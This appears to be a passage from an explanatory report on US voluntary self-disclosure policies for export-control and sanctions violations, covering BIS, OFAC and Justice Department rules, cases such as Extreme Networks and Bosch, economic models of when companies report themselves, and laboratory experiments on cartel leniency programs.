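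BIS was more optimistic. In *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024), it credited its new policies with a rise of nearly 20 percent in industry tips that produced actionable leads.

### Permission to deal with the goods

The ban on knowingly dealing with goods involved in a violation may be a more urgent problem for a company that discovers one than the eventual fine. For example, a manufacturer that learns it shipped a machine without the required license cannot lawfully send a technician to repair it. Disclosing the shipment does not lift the ban, and BIS treats a company that has filed a disclosure as knowing that a violation may have occurred.

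The company can ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with the goods. It must explain when and how the violation happened, identify the goods and the parties, and state what it wants to do. If BIS agrees, later dealings that the permission covers are lawful, but the company remains liable for the original violation and may still need a license to send the goods elsewhere. Bringing them back to the United States requires only a notice to BIS.

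Until 2024, only a company that had filed a self-disclosure could request this permission. Now anyone can, including an innocent buyer that finds out its supplier broke the law. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog suggests BIS made the change partly because of a rise in requests about goods sent to Russia and Belarus, including aircraft.

An innocent buyer that asks for permission is in effect filing a third-party report, whether or not it expects to need leniency. If its business depends on those goods, the need for permission is probably a much stronger reason to report than credit in a hypothetical future case. But the buyer needs permission only if it knows of the violation, in BIS's broad sense of the word. The ban covers dealings with the item itself, so a company that merely suspects a customer of breaking an unrelated rule doesn't need permission.

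### Higher penalties and less outreach since 2024

BIS does not appear to have amended these rules in 2025 or 2026. The disclosure provisions on its website in December 2025 still had the 2024 wording. So did the guidelines' passage on warning letters in the copy that CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, checked in August 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips amends ten parts of the export regulations, but not the two that contain the disclosure rule and the penalty guidelines. A data center that breaks the new rule can therefore seek the same credit as any other exporter, and faces the same risk if it stays silent.

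BIS has become much more severe without changing the guidelines. Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (March 2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to raise fines substantially. Torres Trade Law puts BIS penalties at $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. One or two large settlements can make up most of a year's total, so a comparison over several years is more reliable. In October 2026, Newsroom America carried a notice from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that described export-control fines as three times their recent average.

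Companies have meanwhile been getting less help from the government. In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed as penalties rose, and concluded that effective compliance programs mattered more than ever. In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), also from CSIS, described the department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, and set out four steps to keep the compliance burden manageable.

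In March 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, urged staff to limit their conversations with exporters to pending license applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that many of the agency's activities had paused or slowed over the following year.

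More money may not reverse this. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress in February that its enforcement resources were "spread thin" and that new funding would pay for more outreach to business as well as more investigations. But Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* found no mention of expanding outreach or guidance in BIS's statement on its budget request. The request included $151.9 million for 290 new special agents. More agents should make violations more likely to be discovered, which should make disclosure more attractive. But with less guidance, more companies will probably break complicated rules by accident, and some may not realize it in time to report it.

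CSIS noted in September that pending legislation could increase fines. Congress.wiki's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* summarizes one House bill, H.R. 5853, that would raise the civil maximum and might apply retroactively. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has asked for stronger penalties. The Free Press Journal reports that he contrasted the current fixed maximum with the $1.2 million per violation available under the law on military exports. Under the present guidelines, a higher statutory maximum would raise the base penalty only in egregious cases, because the base penalty in other cases depends on the value of the transaction. It would also give BIS more room to increase any penalty for aggravating factors, including a decision not to disclose.

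## When the Justice Department declines to prosecute a company that reports itself

A company that settles with OFAC or BIS can still face criminal charges if it broke the law willfully. The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes took its present form in March 2026. Under a decision not to prosecute, called a declination, the company gives up its profits from the violation but pays no criminal fine and avoids a conviction.

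### The National Security Division's policies from 2016 to 2024

The department's antitrust prosecutors have run a leniency program since 1978, but companies that confessed to other crimes long had no formal policy to rely on and could only hope for leniency. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), prosecutors judged those confessions by general principles that successive deputy attorneys general had set out in memoranda.

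The NSD issued its first disclosure policy in 2016 and revised it in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), three lawyers at Covington, write in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* that each revision made the policy more lenient, but that the NSD always offered less than other parts of the department. The 2019 version offered a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which prosecutors agree not to charge a company that meets stated conditions. The Department of Justice (2019) modeled its definitions of disclosure, cooperation and remediation closely on those in its foreign bribery policy.

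According to Steptoe, by 2024 a company that disclosed, cooperated and repaired the damage could expect a non-prosecution agreement with no criminal fine. Prosecutors could go further and decline the case, but the policy did not lead companies to expect that. They declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a biochemical company, in 2024 and the nonprofit Universities Space Research Association in 2025. Fagell and colleagues regard both organizations mainly as victims of fraud by their own employees.

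Prosecutors don't charge a company that receives a declination or a non-prosecution agreement. But the agreement usually imposes obligations for several years, and prosecutors can still bring the case if the company doesn't meet them.

### The department-wide policy of March 2026

On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department issued its Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy, which covers all corporate crime except criminal antitrust violations. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the policy's aim as "uniformity, predictability, and fairness". The policy largely extends to the whole department a framework that the Criminal Division, which handles most large fraud and bribery cases, adopted in May 2025.

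On March 30, the NSD applied the policy to its own cases and gave companies a dedicated email address for disclosures. In *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb read the NSD's statement as a claim to be the first place companies should go with such cases.

### The four conditions for a declination

The company must first report the crime to the Justice Department. According to McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*, the report doesn't qualify if the department already knows about the misconduct, the company already has a duty to disclose it, or the company waits unreasonably long. The policy sets no general deadline in days. A company that reports in good faith to the wrong office within the department still qualifies if the matter later reaches the right one. Before 2026, a company that made that mistake lost credit for its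 disclosure, according to Gibson Dunn's *Key Takeaways from DOJ's First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, is an example of a company that reported itself too late. Its employees in Russia had sold equipment to a missile manufacturer owned by a sanctioned company and hidden the buyer's identity from compliance staff. In April 2022 a whistleblower told the company about part of this, and it investigated with the help of outside lawyers. It reopened the investigation some months later after receiving more allegations. In October a journalist contacted the company with further evidence, and the company reported itself to the NSD days before the article appeared. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026),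 the department considered this too late because the company expected the press to publish the story anyway.

A company that waits to be sure of its facts before reporting itself therefore risks losing the chance of a declination. The department gave Extreme Networks significant credit for investigating in good faith but did not grant it a declination. In June 2026 it accepted a disclosure from the German manufacturer Bosch as timely although the company's internal investigation was still under way. The safer course is evidently to report before finishing the investigation, as it is with OFAC and BIS.

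The second condition is full cooperation. Extreme Networks handed over nearly 400,000 documents, provided translations, made employees available for interviews and agreed to suspend the statute of limitations. Prosecutors also expect a company to volunteer relevant facts. The policy protects only companies, and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that it still emphasizes individual accountability. A company may therefore have to supply evidence against managers who took part in the crime, and they could be prosecuted even when the company is not. Those managers may also be the people deciding whether to report.

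Third, the company must repair the damage in a timely and appropriate way, which the department calls remediation. Extreme Networks closed its Russian subsidiary, ended its relationship with the distributor, hired more compliance staff and improved its checks on the final users of its products. Bosch disciplined employees and expanded its compliance organization.

Compliance programs matter mainly at this stage. The four conditions for a declination do not include having a good program at the time of the violation. The department declined to prosecute Bosch even though it found the company's trade compliance staff ill-equipped to give accurate advice on the rule the company broke. A program still helps a company discover a crime soon enough to report it, but a company that builds one only after the crime can get the same declination as a company that had one for years.

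The last condition is that there are no aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors consider the nature and seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, the severity of the harm and the company's past offenses. A company that offends again within five years may fail this condition, according to the National Law Review. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute a company that fails it, after weighing the aggravating circumstances against the quality of its disclosure, cooperation and remediation, but this discretion makes the outcome harder to predict.

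### What happens when a company falls short

The policy divides cases into three parts. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* gives the main terms, which include fine reductions measured from the low end of the range in the US Sentencing Guidelines, the rules federal courts use to calculate sentences. If a company's range starts at $4 million, for example, the reduction is calculated from $4 million. A monitor is an outside expert who checks the company's compliance for a set period, usually at the company's expense.

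| The company's position | Usual outcome | Criminal fine in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Part I: it met all four conditions | Declination | None |
| Part II: it cooperated and remediated, but its good-faith report did not qualify or there were aggravating circumstances | Non-prosecution agreement for less than three years, with no monitor and 50 to 75 percent off | $1 million to $2 million |
| Part III: it qualified for neither, for example because it never reported | Prosecutors decide the form, length and conditions, with at most 50 percent off | At least $2 million, if they measure from the low end |

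Part II covers what the department calls "near misses". Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* quotes the policy as requiring that the defective report or the aggravating circumstances be the only reason the company missed a declination. Prosecutors need not offer a non-prosecution agreement if the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or if there are several of them.

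KPMG's *DOJ Extends Corporate Enforcement Policy Department-Wide* gives the limit for Part III. The ranges of fine reductions under Parts II and III meet at 50 percent, so a company that reports too late could pay the same fine as one that never reported but cooperated fully once prosecutors began investigating. Its report would then have earned it a non-prosecution agreement and freedom from a monitor, but no larger fine reduction. Companies that depend on government contracts or bank loans may value the agreement more than the fine reduction, because a conviction can endanger those contracts and loans.

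In October 2026 Extreme Networks became the first company to receive a near-miss agreement. It paid a fine of $487,860.92 and forfeited the same amount. The policy calls for a term of less than three years, but this agreement lasts three, a small difference that shows even the policy's numerical terms are not quite fixed.

### Giving up the profits

A company that receives a declination must still surrender what it gained from the crime and compensate any victims. Suppose a manufacturer willfully sold $5 million of pumps to a sanctioned buyer and made a $1 million profit. After a declination, it pays the government $1 million, which leaves it roughly where it would have been without the sales, apart from legal costs and any civil penalty.

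The department may credit part of this payment toward a fine in a parallel civil case, as it did for Bosch, so that the company does not pay twice for the same gain. The size of the payment depends on what prosecutors count as the gain. Bosch gave up its pre-tax profit, while Extreme Networks forfeited a sum close to its entire revenue from the sales, which was less than $500,000. If the manufacturer had to surrender its revenue, it would owe $5 million.

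Surrendering profits is a weak deterrent by itself. If a company could always confess at the last moment and return the money, it would risk little by breaking the law, since it would keep the profits whenever nobody noticed. The department's timing rules are meant to prevent this by treating a report made just before a newspaper article as too late. The full reward is reserved for companies that come forward while they could still realistically stay silent.

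### Acquired companies and whistleblowers

Under the NSD's 2024 policy, prosecutors would presumptively decline to prosecute a buyer that disclosed violations by a business it had recently acquired, but this presumption did not cover the acquired business. In 2025 the private equity firm White Deer received a declination under the policy, while Unicat, the company it had bought, received a non-prosecution agreement.

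The distinction makes sense because the buyer did nothing wrong, and punishing it would discourage buyers from looking closely at what they had acquired. The general rule of the 2026 policy applies to any company that meets the four conditions, so an acquired business that meets them has a better argument than before for its own declination.

If an employee reports misconduct to the department before the company does, the company normally can no longer disclose anything the department doesn't already know. The policy makes an exception when the employee reports both within the company and to the department's whistleblower award program, which pays for certain tips. In that case, the company can still qualify for a declination if it reports quickly after receiving the internal complaint.

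Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, the company had 120 days after the complaint to report. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) notes that it must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after the complaint. Corporate Compliance Insights' *One CEP to Rule Them All* warns that prosecutors could therefore find a report too slow even within the 120 days.

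The exception is still more generous than OFAC's rule, under which a company generally loses its disclosure credit if an employee's tip reaches the government first. It also gives companies a reason to take internal complaints seriously, because a company that ignores one for four months loses the exception, and the employee may already be talking to prosecutors.

### Why a report to OFAC or BIS is not enough

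Companies usually report sanctions and export problems to OFAC or BIS, but a report to either agency alone generally earns no credit from prosecutors. JD Supra's *Closing the gap* describes this as an attempt to stop companies from seeking a friendlier agency outside the Justice Department. The department may make case-by-case exceptions for good-faith disclosures to regulators, but a company cannot count on one.

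The company often does not know at first whether a crime took place. Suppose the manufacturer finds ten shipments to a forbidden buyer. If the sales team misread the ownership records, the case is civil and prosecutors have no reason to be involved, but it may be criminal if a sales manager knew who the buyer was and altered the paperwork. The company may need months of interviews and email searches to find out which happened.

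If the company first reports only to BIS and then discovers the altered paperwork, BIS may already have referred the case to the Justice Department. Prosecutors would then know about the crime before the company told them, and the company would probably qualify only for a near miss. If it reports to the NSD at once, it protects its chance of a declination but may prompt a criminal investigation into an honest mistake. Faegre Drinker's *The New DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy’s Application to National Security-Related Investigations* (2026) also describes the risk that a report to prosecutors will lead OFAC, BIS or other regulators to open their own inquiries.

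Agencies may judge the same report differently, even if a company notifies them all on the same day. According to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026), OFAC treated Extreme Networks' disclosure as voluntary even though the Justice Department found it untimely. OFAC's definition of voluntary disclosure depends mainly on whether a government agency already knew about the violation, so a forthcoming newspaper article did not matter in the same way.

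OFAC also classed the case as egregious. The disclosure halved the base penalty to $1,699,650, and OFAC then took off another 10 percent. Although the disclosure came too late for prosecutors, it saved the company about $1.7 million on the base penalty, more than the $975,722 it paid to settle the criminal case.

The Justice Department cannot bind other agencies, as LexBlog notes, so a declination does not limit the penalties they can impose. Bosch paid BIS a fine about three times as large as the profits it surrendered. For a company worried mainly about cost, the criminal policy may resolve only the smaller part of what it has to pay.

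The policy also leaves some uncertainty within the department, because either the head of the NSD or a local US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, can approve a resolution. Fagell and colleagues ask which of them will control a national-security case that a company reports to a US attorney. Michael Harper, a lawyer, told The Washington Times (2026) that he will wait to see whether some offices try to become known as friendlier to companies that report themselves.

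### Leniency for national-security crimes

The NSD was less generous than other prosecutors because, as it explained in its 2024 policy, violations of sanctions and export controls harm or could harm national security, which "distinguishes these cases from other types of corporate wrongdoing." A company that defrauded its customers can repay them, but if it sold guidance components to a missile manufacturer, surrendering the profit does not recover the components, and the people the missiles may harm will probably never be compensated. On this view, such a crime deserves at least a formal agreement and continuing supervision, even if the company confessed.

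The seriousness of the harm is also a reason to encourage companies to report themselves. Officials who learn early about a dangerous export may be able to stop the next shipment, trace the goods and prosecute the people responsible. They lose these opportunities if the company stays silent for fear of harsh treatment. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* quotes Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that the new policy "creates incentives for companies to come forward". A company can weigh those incentives only if it can estimate what prosecutors will do.

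The arguments for and against leniency conflict most clearly when the company would otherwise have escaped detection. Leniency mostly gives up punishment when the government would have found the crime anyway. But if the crime would have stayed hidden, the government can punish the company only if it confesses, and some companies will not confess under a harsher policy. The case for a predictable declination is therefore strongest for hidden crimes, provided that the department keeps denying it to companies that confess only because someone is about to expose them.

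Even a single written policy does not guarantee predictable results. Fagell and colleagues point out that prosecutors may treat almost every trade-control crime as too serious for a declination because it involves national security, or they may compare each case with other trade-control crimes and decline to prosecute the less harmful ones. The policy does not specify which approach they should take. The NSD's old policy, which the new one replaced, at least listed examples of aggravating factors. Faegre Drinker warns that national-security prosecutors may regard even a seemingly minor, technical export violation as serious if it involved sensitive technology or a foreign adversary.

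Before 2026, a company deciding whether to report itself to the NSD had very few public examples to consult. Fagell and colleagues count four public resolutions in the decade when the NSD had its own policies, including the two unusual declinations and a 2021 non-prosecution agreement with the software company SAP. The NSD may have closed other cases without publicity.

Fagell and colleagues describe the result as a chicken-and-egg problem in which the NSD cannot issue declinations until companies disclose, and companies may hesitate to disclose until they see declinations in ordinary commercial cases. Bosch has now received such a declination, although it sold restricted products to the Chinese technology company Huawei for four years. The Department of Justice found no aggravating circumstances, according to its *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide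 Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The Bosch declination is hard to reconcile with the view that any export to a foreign adversary is too serious to decline. Extreme Networks lost its declination because of timing, so its case is weaker evidence of how prosecutors judge seriousness.

Neither case shows that the new policy persuades companies to report. Both companies benefited from its terms, but Extreme Networks disclosed more than three years before the department issued it, and Bosch, whose case ended three months after it was issued, had probably disclosed before then too. Their treatment may encourage others to report, but a company that does so in 2027 will be relying on the NSD to interpret "seriousness" as it did for Bosch.

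## Economic models of when a company reports itself

A company that has found its own violation can estimate from the agencies' policies how much it would save by disclosing. It also has to estimate the chance that the government will find the violation anyway. Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled how companies decide whether to disclose, along with their prior decisions about whether to break the law and whether to look for violations.

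### When disclosure costs less than silence

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let F be the penalty it pays if the government catches it, and p the probability that this happens. Staying silent then costs pF on average. If the company discloses, it pays only a fraction r of the penalty, but it also spends an amount c on lawyers, document searches and staff time. It discloses when

rF + c < pF

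or, dividing by F, when p is greater than r + c/F.

If a violation carries a $10 million penalty and disclosing it halves the penalty but adds $1 million in expenses, a company that discloses pays $6 million. Staying silent costs more on average only if the chance of detection is above 60 percent.

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Penalty if the company stays silent and is caught | The company discloses if p is above |
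|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent discount | $6 million | $10 million | 0.6 |
| 50 percent discount, 50 percent surcharge for concealment | $6 million | $15 million | 0.4 |
| 90 percent discount | $2 million | $10 million | 0.2 |
| No penalty after disclosure | $1 million | $10 million | 0.1 |

Even a complete waiver of the penalty does not persuade a company to disclose if it puts the chance of detection below 10 percent, because it still has to pay its lawyers. With the surcharge, a company discloses once it puts that chance above 40 percent, rather than 60 percent, and disclosing companies pay no less than before. A discount alone would have to reach 70 percent to have the same effect. But the government can impose the surcharge only if it can show that the company knew about the violation and did not report it.

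The cost of disclosing matters most in small cases. If the full penalty were $2 million and the expenses still $1 million, a company with a 50 percent discount would pay $1 million in penalties and $1 million in expenses, so it would gain nothing by disclosing even if detection were certain. BIS reduces this problem by accepting short emails for minor violations, which lowers c.

The relevant p is the chance that the government will detect a violation the company has already found. This is often higher than the chance of detecting one that nobody has noticed, since an internal investigation creates records and makes more employees aware of the violation. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) applied this test to the US Sentencing Guidelines. They calculated that a large firm might get only 50 percent off its fine for reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility,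 and would then report only if its chance of being caught was at least 50 percent. Their threshold is lower than 0.6 because they left out the cost of disclosing.

### What the government gains from a confession

The standard argument for rewarding disclosure is that it makes enforcement cheaper. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that a government can get the same deterrence for less money if it lets violators confess and pay a smaller, certain penalty. Malik (1993) also found that self-reporting lowers the cost of reaching a given level of compliance, in an analysis that Kaplow and Shavell describe as independent of theirs.

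Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 exporters, inspects 30 percent of them at random and fines each violator it finds $1 million. Breaking the rules then costs an exporter $300,000 on average, and 200 exporters decide that it is worth it. The regulator inspects 300 exporters and catches 60 violators. Now it lets any violator confess and pay $300,000. Violators lose nothing on average by confessing, and would come out ahead if the payment were slightly lower, so all 200 confess. The regulator still inspects 30 percent of the other 800, which takes 240 inspections, 60 fewer than before, and it collects the same $60 million in fines. Breaking the rules costs as much as before, so no more exporters do it.

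In this scheme, the right discount rises as the chance of detection falls. A violation with a 30 percent chance of detection should get a 70 percent discount, and one with a 10 percent chance should get 90 percent. A flat 50 percent discount is right only for violations with a 50 percent chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell observed that actual reductions were often modest even where the chance of punishment was well below 100 percent, and concluded that larger incentives would lead to more reports.

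The savings also depend on how the government finds violators. If investigators recover American chips from a missile and do not know who sold them, one confession can end the search. Confessions save little if officers have to keep watching anyway, as police do for speeding drivers. Processing confessions also costs money, because the government handles every violator's case and not just those it would have caught. If each inspection in the example costs $10,000, the regulator saves $600,000 on inspections but has 140 more cases to process. It saves money overall only if processing each case costs less than about $4,300. OFAC and BIS review long accounts of complicated transactions, so they could easily spend more than that.

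Disclosure may still be useful if it lets someone repair the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, pointed out that firms that do not report themselves repair the damage only when the authorities catch them. In the example, only 60 of the 200 violators would then make repairs, whereas all 200 could start after confessing. For an exporter, repair might mean recovering equipment before the buyer passes it on.

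### Why liability can discourage a company from looking

In the models so far, the company knows about its violation. Most companies learn of violations by looking for them, and *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) gives a reason they might choose not to look. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, which reduces the company's expected penalties, but it also makes the remaining violations easier for the government to find, which increases those penalties.

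Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company that is liable for everything its employees do. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If the penalty is $10 million per violation, the company expects to pay $10 million without monitoring and $15 million with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. A higher penalty discourages monitoring even more. At $20 million per violation, the expected penalties are $20 million without monitoring and $30 million with it.

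Monitoring raises a company's expected penalties when it uncovers many more violations than it prevents. If it instead deterred four of the five employees, expected penalties would fall to $5 million, and the company would monitor as long as doing so cost less than the $5 million saved.

The government can benefit from a company's monitoring even if the company reports nothing, because it can subpoena the records. A corporation has no constitutional right to withhold them because they are incriminating. Arlen and Kraakman cite the securities firm Princeton Newport, whose own trading records and taped phone calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

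The problem affects only some parts of a compliance program. Software that blocks an order from a sanctioned buyer prevents a violation without creating evidence of one, so the threat of a penalty gives a company a good reason to install it. An audit of the last five years of sales mainly reveals violations that have already happened. A company that faces full liability for whatever the audit finds therefore has a reason to buy the software and skip the audit.

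Employees may also doubt that the company will do the monitoring it has announced. Suppose they believe the announcement and only three break the law. If the company then doesn't monitor, the probability of detection stays at one in five and it expects to pay $6 million. If it does monitor, it expects to pay $15 million plus the cost of monitoring. Employees who understand this have little reason to believe the announcement.

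### Layered penalties

One solution is to excuse any company that monitored properly. It could then look for violations without fear of penalties. But it would no longer pay for the harm its employees cause, so it would do too much risky business and have less reason to take precautions that the law doesn't specifically require.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is two levels of penalty. A company pays a reduced penalty, which they call the residual sanction, if it monitored, investigated and reported as it should. Otherwise it pays a higher default sanction. The residual sanction equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that on average even a well-run company pays for all the harm its employees cause.

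Suppose that each violation does $1 million of harm and monitoring costs $500,000. With monitoring, the government detects half of the violations, so the residual sanction is $2 million per detected violation. A company that monitors and has three violations expects to pay $3 million in sanctions, or $3.5 million including the cost of monitoring. Without monitoring, it has five violations, each with a one-in-five chance of detection, so it expects to be sanctioned for one. Monitoring is therefore no more expensive than not monitoring if the default sanction is at least $3.5 million per detected violation.

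The default sanction must also be high enough to make the company report what it finds. If the default sanction is $3.5 million and the government has an 80 percent chance of discovering the violation, silence costs the company $2.8 million on average. Reporting costs $2 million, so the company reports. If the chance is only 40 percent, silence costs $1.4 million on average, and the default sanction has to rise to $5 million for silence to cost as much as reporting. The higher default sanction raises the discount for reporting to 60 percent, but a company that reports still pays $2 million.

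Arlen and Kraakman prefer to reward monitoring and reporting separately in many cases. If a company must do both to earn any reduction in its penalty, and it fears that its staff will hide what they find, it may decide that monitoring is pointless. They also object to withholding the full reduction from a company that monitored well but whose violation the government found first. Such a rule can lead companies to spend too much on monitoring in order to find violations before the government does. OFAC, BIS and the Justice Department all make disclosure credit depend on whether the company comes forward before the government finds the violation.

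Their scheme works only if officials can recognize good monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman think this is often manageable, because a court only has to ask whether some further step would have been worth its cost. *Organizational Misconduct* argues instead that courts and agencies know too little about which programs work, and that companies therefore adopt largely cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. Officials can check whether a company reported a violation more easily than they can judge whether its training and audits were any good. The models therefore support discounts for disclosure more strongly than discounts for compliance programs.

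### Whether discounts encourage violations

A discount can also make breaking the law cheaper. If the company in the earlier example, which faces a $10 million penalty, has a 50 percent chance of being caught, a planned violation costs it $5 million on average without a discount. With a 90 percent discount, it can break the law, confess and pay $2 million, including its expenses. A forbidden deal that earns $3 million would therefore lose money on average without the discount but make a $1 million profit with it.

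Kaplow and Shavell's model avoids this by setting the cost of confessing equal to the expected cost of silence. In the notation above, the government chooses the discount that makes rF + c = pF, or a very slightly larger one. For this company, that discount is 60 percent. The company then pays $4 million in penalties and $1 million in expenses, so breaking the law still costs $5 million.

To do this exactly, the government would have to know p for each company and set each discount separately. Suppose instead that it offers 50 percent to two exporters, one with a 30 percent chance of being caught and the other with an 80 percent chance. The first stays silent, because its expected cost is $3 million if it stays silent and $6 million if it discloses. The second discloses, which lowers its expected cost from $8 million to $6 million. The discount therefore leads to disclosure only of the violation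 the government would probably have found anyway, and it weakens deterrence for that violation.

A higher penalty for silence can fix this. If the government charged $27 million for a concealed violation and $7 million for a disclosed one, both exporters would disclose, and each would pay $8 million, including expenses. Neither would pay less than before the discount. In these models, the objection no longer holds when the government can raise the penalty for silence far enough and can prove that a silent company knew what it had done. Statutory maximums and a company's assets limit how high the penalty can be.

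*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models what happens when penalties are too low to deter misconduct. In each period, a company chooses how much harmful business to do, and the government has a 40 percent chance of catching it. In one example, the fine takes two-thirds of the profits from misconduct. Without a discount for confessing, the company continues until it is caught. With a 50 percent discount, it does almost three times as much harmful business and confesses in the third period if the government hasn't caught it by then. The misconduct ends sooner on average, but total expected harm rises by 17 percent. With a 90 percent discount, it rises by 47 percent.

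When the fine takes only a third of the profits, the 50 percent discount reduces harm by about 2 percent. Admati and colleagues conclude that discounts help in their examples only where fines are much too low, and that raising the fines would be better in those cases. If the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, a discount never reduces harm in their model, because a confession cannot end the misconduct early.

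They find a similar problem with rewards for compliance programs. In one example, a company gets 40 percent off its fine for having a program that raises the chance of detection from 40 to 60 percent, and expected harm rises by 22 percent. If the law required the same program without a discount, expected harm would fall by 28 percent.

These percentages come from invented numbers, so they show only that discounts can backfire. The model also assumes that the company plans its misconduct for profit, so it fits an exporter that deliberately supplies a forbidden buyer better than one whose software missed a name or whose sales manager forged the paperwork. It leaves out the repair of past harm, which Innes studied, and savings on enforcement, which Admati and colleagues accept must be weighed against any extra harm. Their objection is still strong against a generous discount for deliberate,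 continuing violations, especially if a company can choose the most profitable moment to confess.

### Where real companies depart from the models

The disclosure condition treats a company as a single decision-maker, but managers and shareholders may want different things. A manager who fears prosecution may argue against disclosure even if it would save the shareholders millions. Senior managers who can blame their subordinates may be too eager to disclose. Arlen and Kraakman assume that managers broadly serve shareholders, and suggest handling exceptions with incentives aimed at individuals, such as rewards for employees who report wrongdoing. Fines on managers may not work because, as Admati and colleagues point out, companies routinely promise to cover them. It is much harder for a company to bear a prison sentence for a manager.

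No company knows p exactly. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some violators stay silent because they underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, and others because they have good reason to think detection is unlikely. A company's estimate of p can also change suddenly, for example if an employee resigns angrily or a journalist calls. A cautious company may disclose even when its estimate is below the threshold, to end the uncertainty, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses.

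The outcome of disclosing is also uncertain, because the report may not qualify for the discount. If a company with a 50 percent discount thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone else has already reported the violation, its expected penalty after disclosing rises from $5 million to $6 million. With its expenses included, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

Disclosure to one agency can also lead to penalties from others, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose these would cost the company another $2 million whether it disclosed the violation or was caught. With a 50 percent discount, disclosing now costs $8 million, while silence risks $12 million, so the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.67. With a 90 percent discount, it rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. Even if the agency waived its penalty, the company would stay silent unless it thought the chance of detection was above 25 percent.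 If the violation is still making money, the company also has to count the profits it would give up by stopping.

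## Experiments and field studies of self-reporting and compliance programs

Economic models predict that a company will report its own violation if it thinks discovery is likely enough and the penalty discount for reporting is large enough. This is hard to test because researchers, like regulators, can't see violations that are neither reported nor detected. If disclosures double after an agency offers a bigger discount, companies may be reporting a larger share of their violations, or they may be committing more of them because the penalty after reporting is lower. Some researchers avoid this problem by running small laboratory markets in which they can observe every violation. Others use government records on price-fixing and pollution, where leniency policies have existed long enough to produce usable data.

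### Price-fixing in the laboratory

A cartel is a group of companies that agree on prices instead of competing. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, divided students at the University of Amsterdam into 52 groups of three. Each student played a company and chose a price between 101 and 110 in each of at least 20 rounds. Only students with the lowest price earned anything, which pushed prices down toward 101. In most versions, the three could discuss prices first if they all agreed to, and doing so counted as forming a cartel.

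When discussing prices carried no risk, groups formed cartels in 47 percent of rounds. The share fell to 27 percent when a cartel had a 15 percent chance of detection in each round and its members risked a fine of a tenth of their revenue. It fell to 13 percent when members could also report the cartel for a small fee, with no fine for the first to report and half the fine for the second. Cartels that formed under these leniency rules collapsed almost at once. A member undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of them, and members reported 78 percent of them to the authority.

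Students still voted to discuss prices about as often under leniency as under fines alone. But about 10 percent of students under leniency, or roughly four people, refused every time, and a single refusal blocked a cartel. With only 13 groups facing fines and 14 facing leniency, those few students could explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, ran a larger experiment, with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome who played in pairs. Except in the version without enforcement, a cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection in each round, and the fine was fixed. Players could report their own cartel on different terms:

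| Rule | Rounds with a cartel | Cartels reported by a member, per round |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 96% | Not possible |
| Fines, which a reporter also pays | 58% | 9% |
| Leniency: a sole reporter pays nothing | 26% | 51% |
| Reward: a sole reporter also receives the partner's fine | 23% | 94% |

Leniency again cut cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Under leniency, players who undercut their partners usually reported the cartel in the same round, before their partners could see the new price. Pairs almost never formed another cartel after that.

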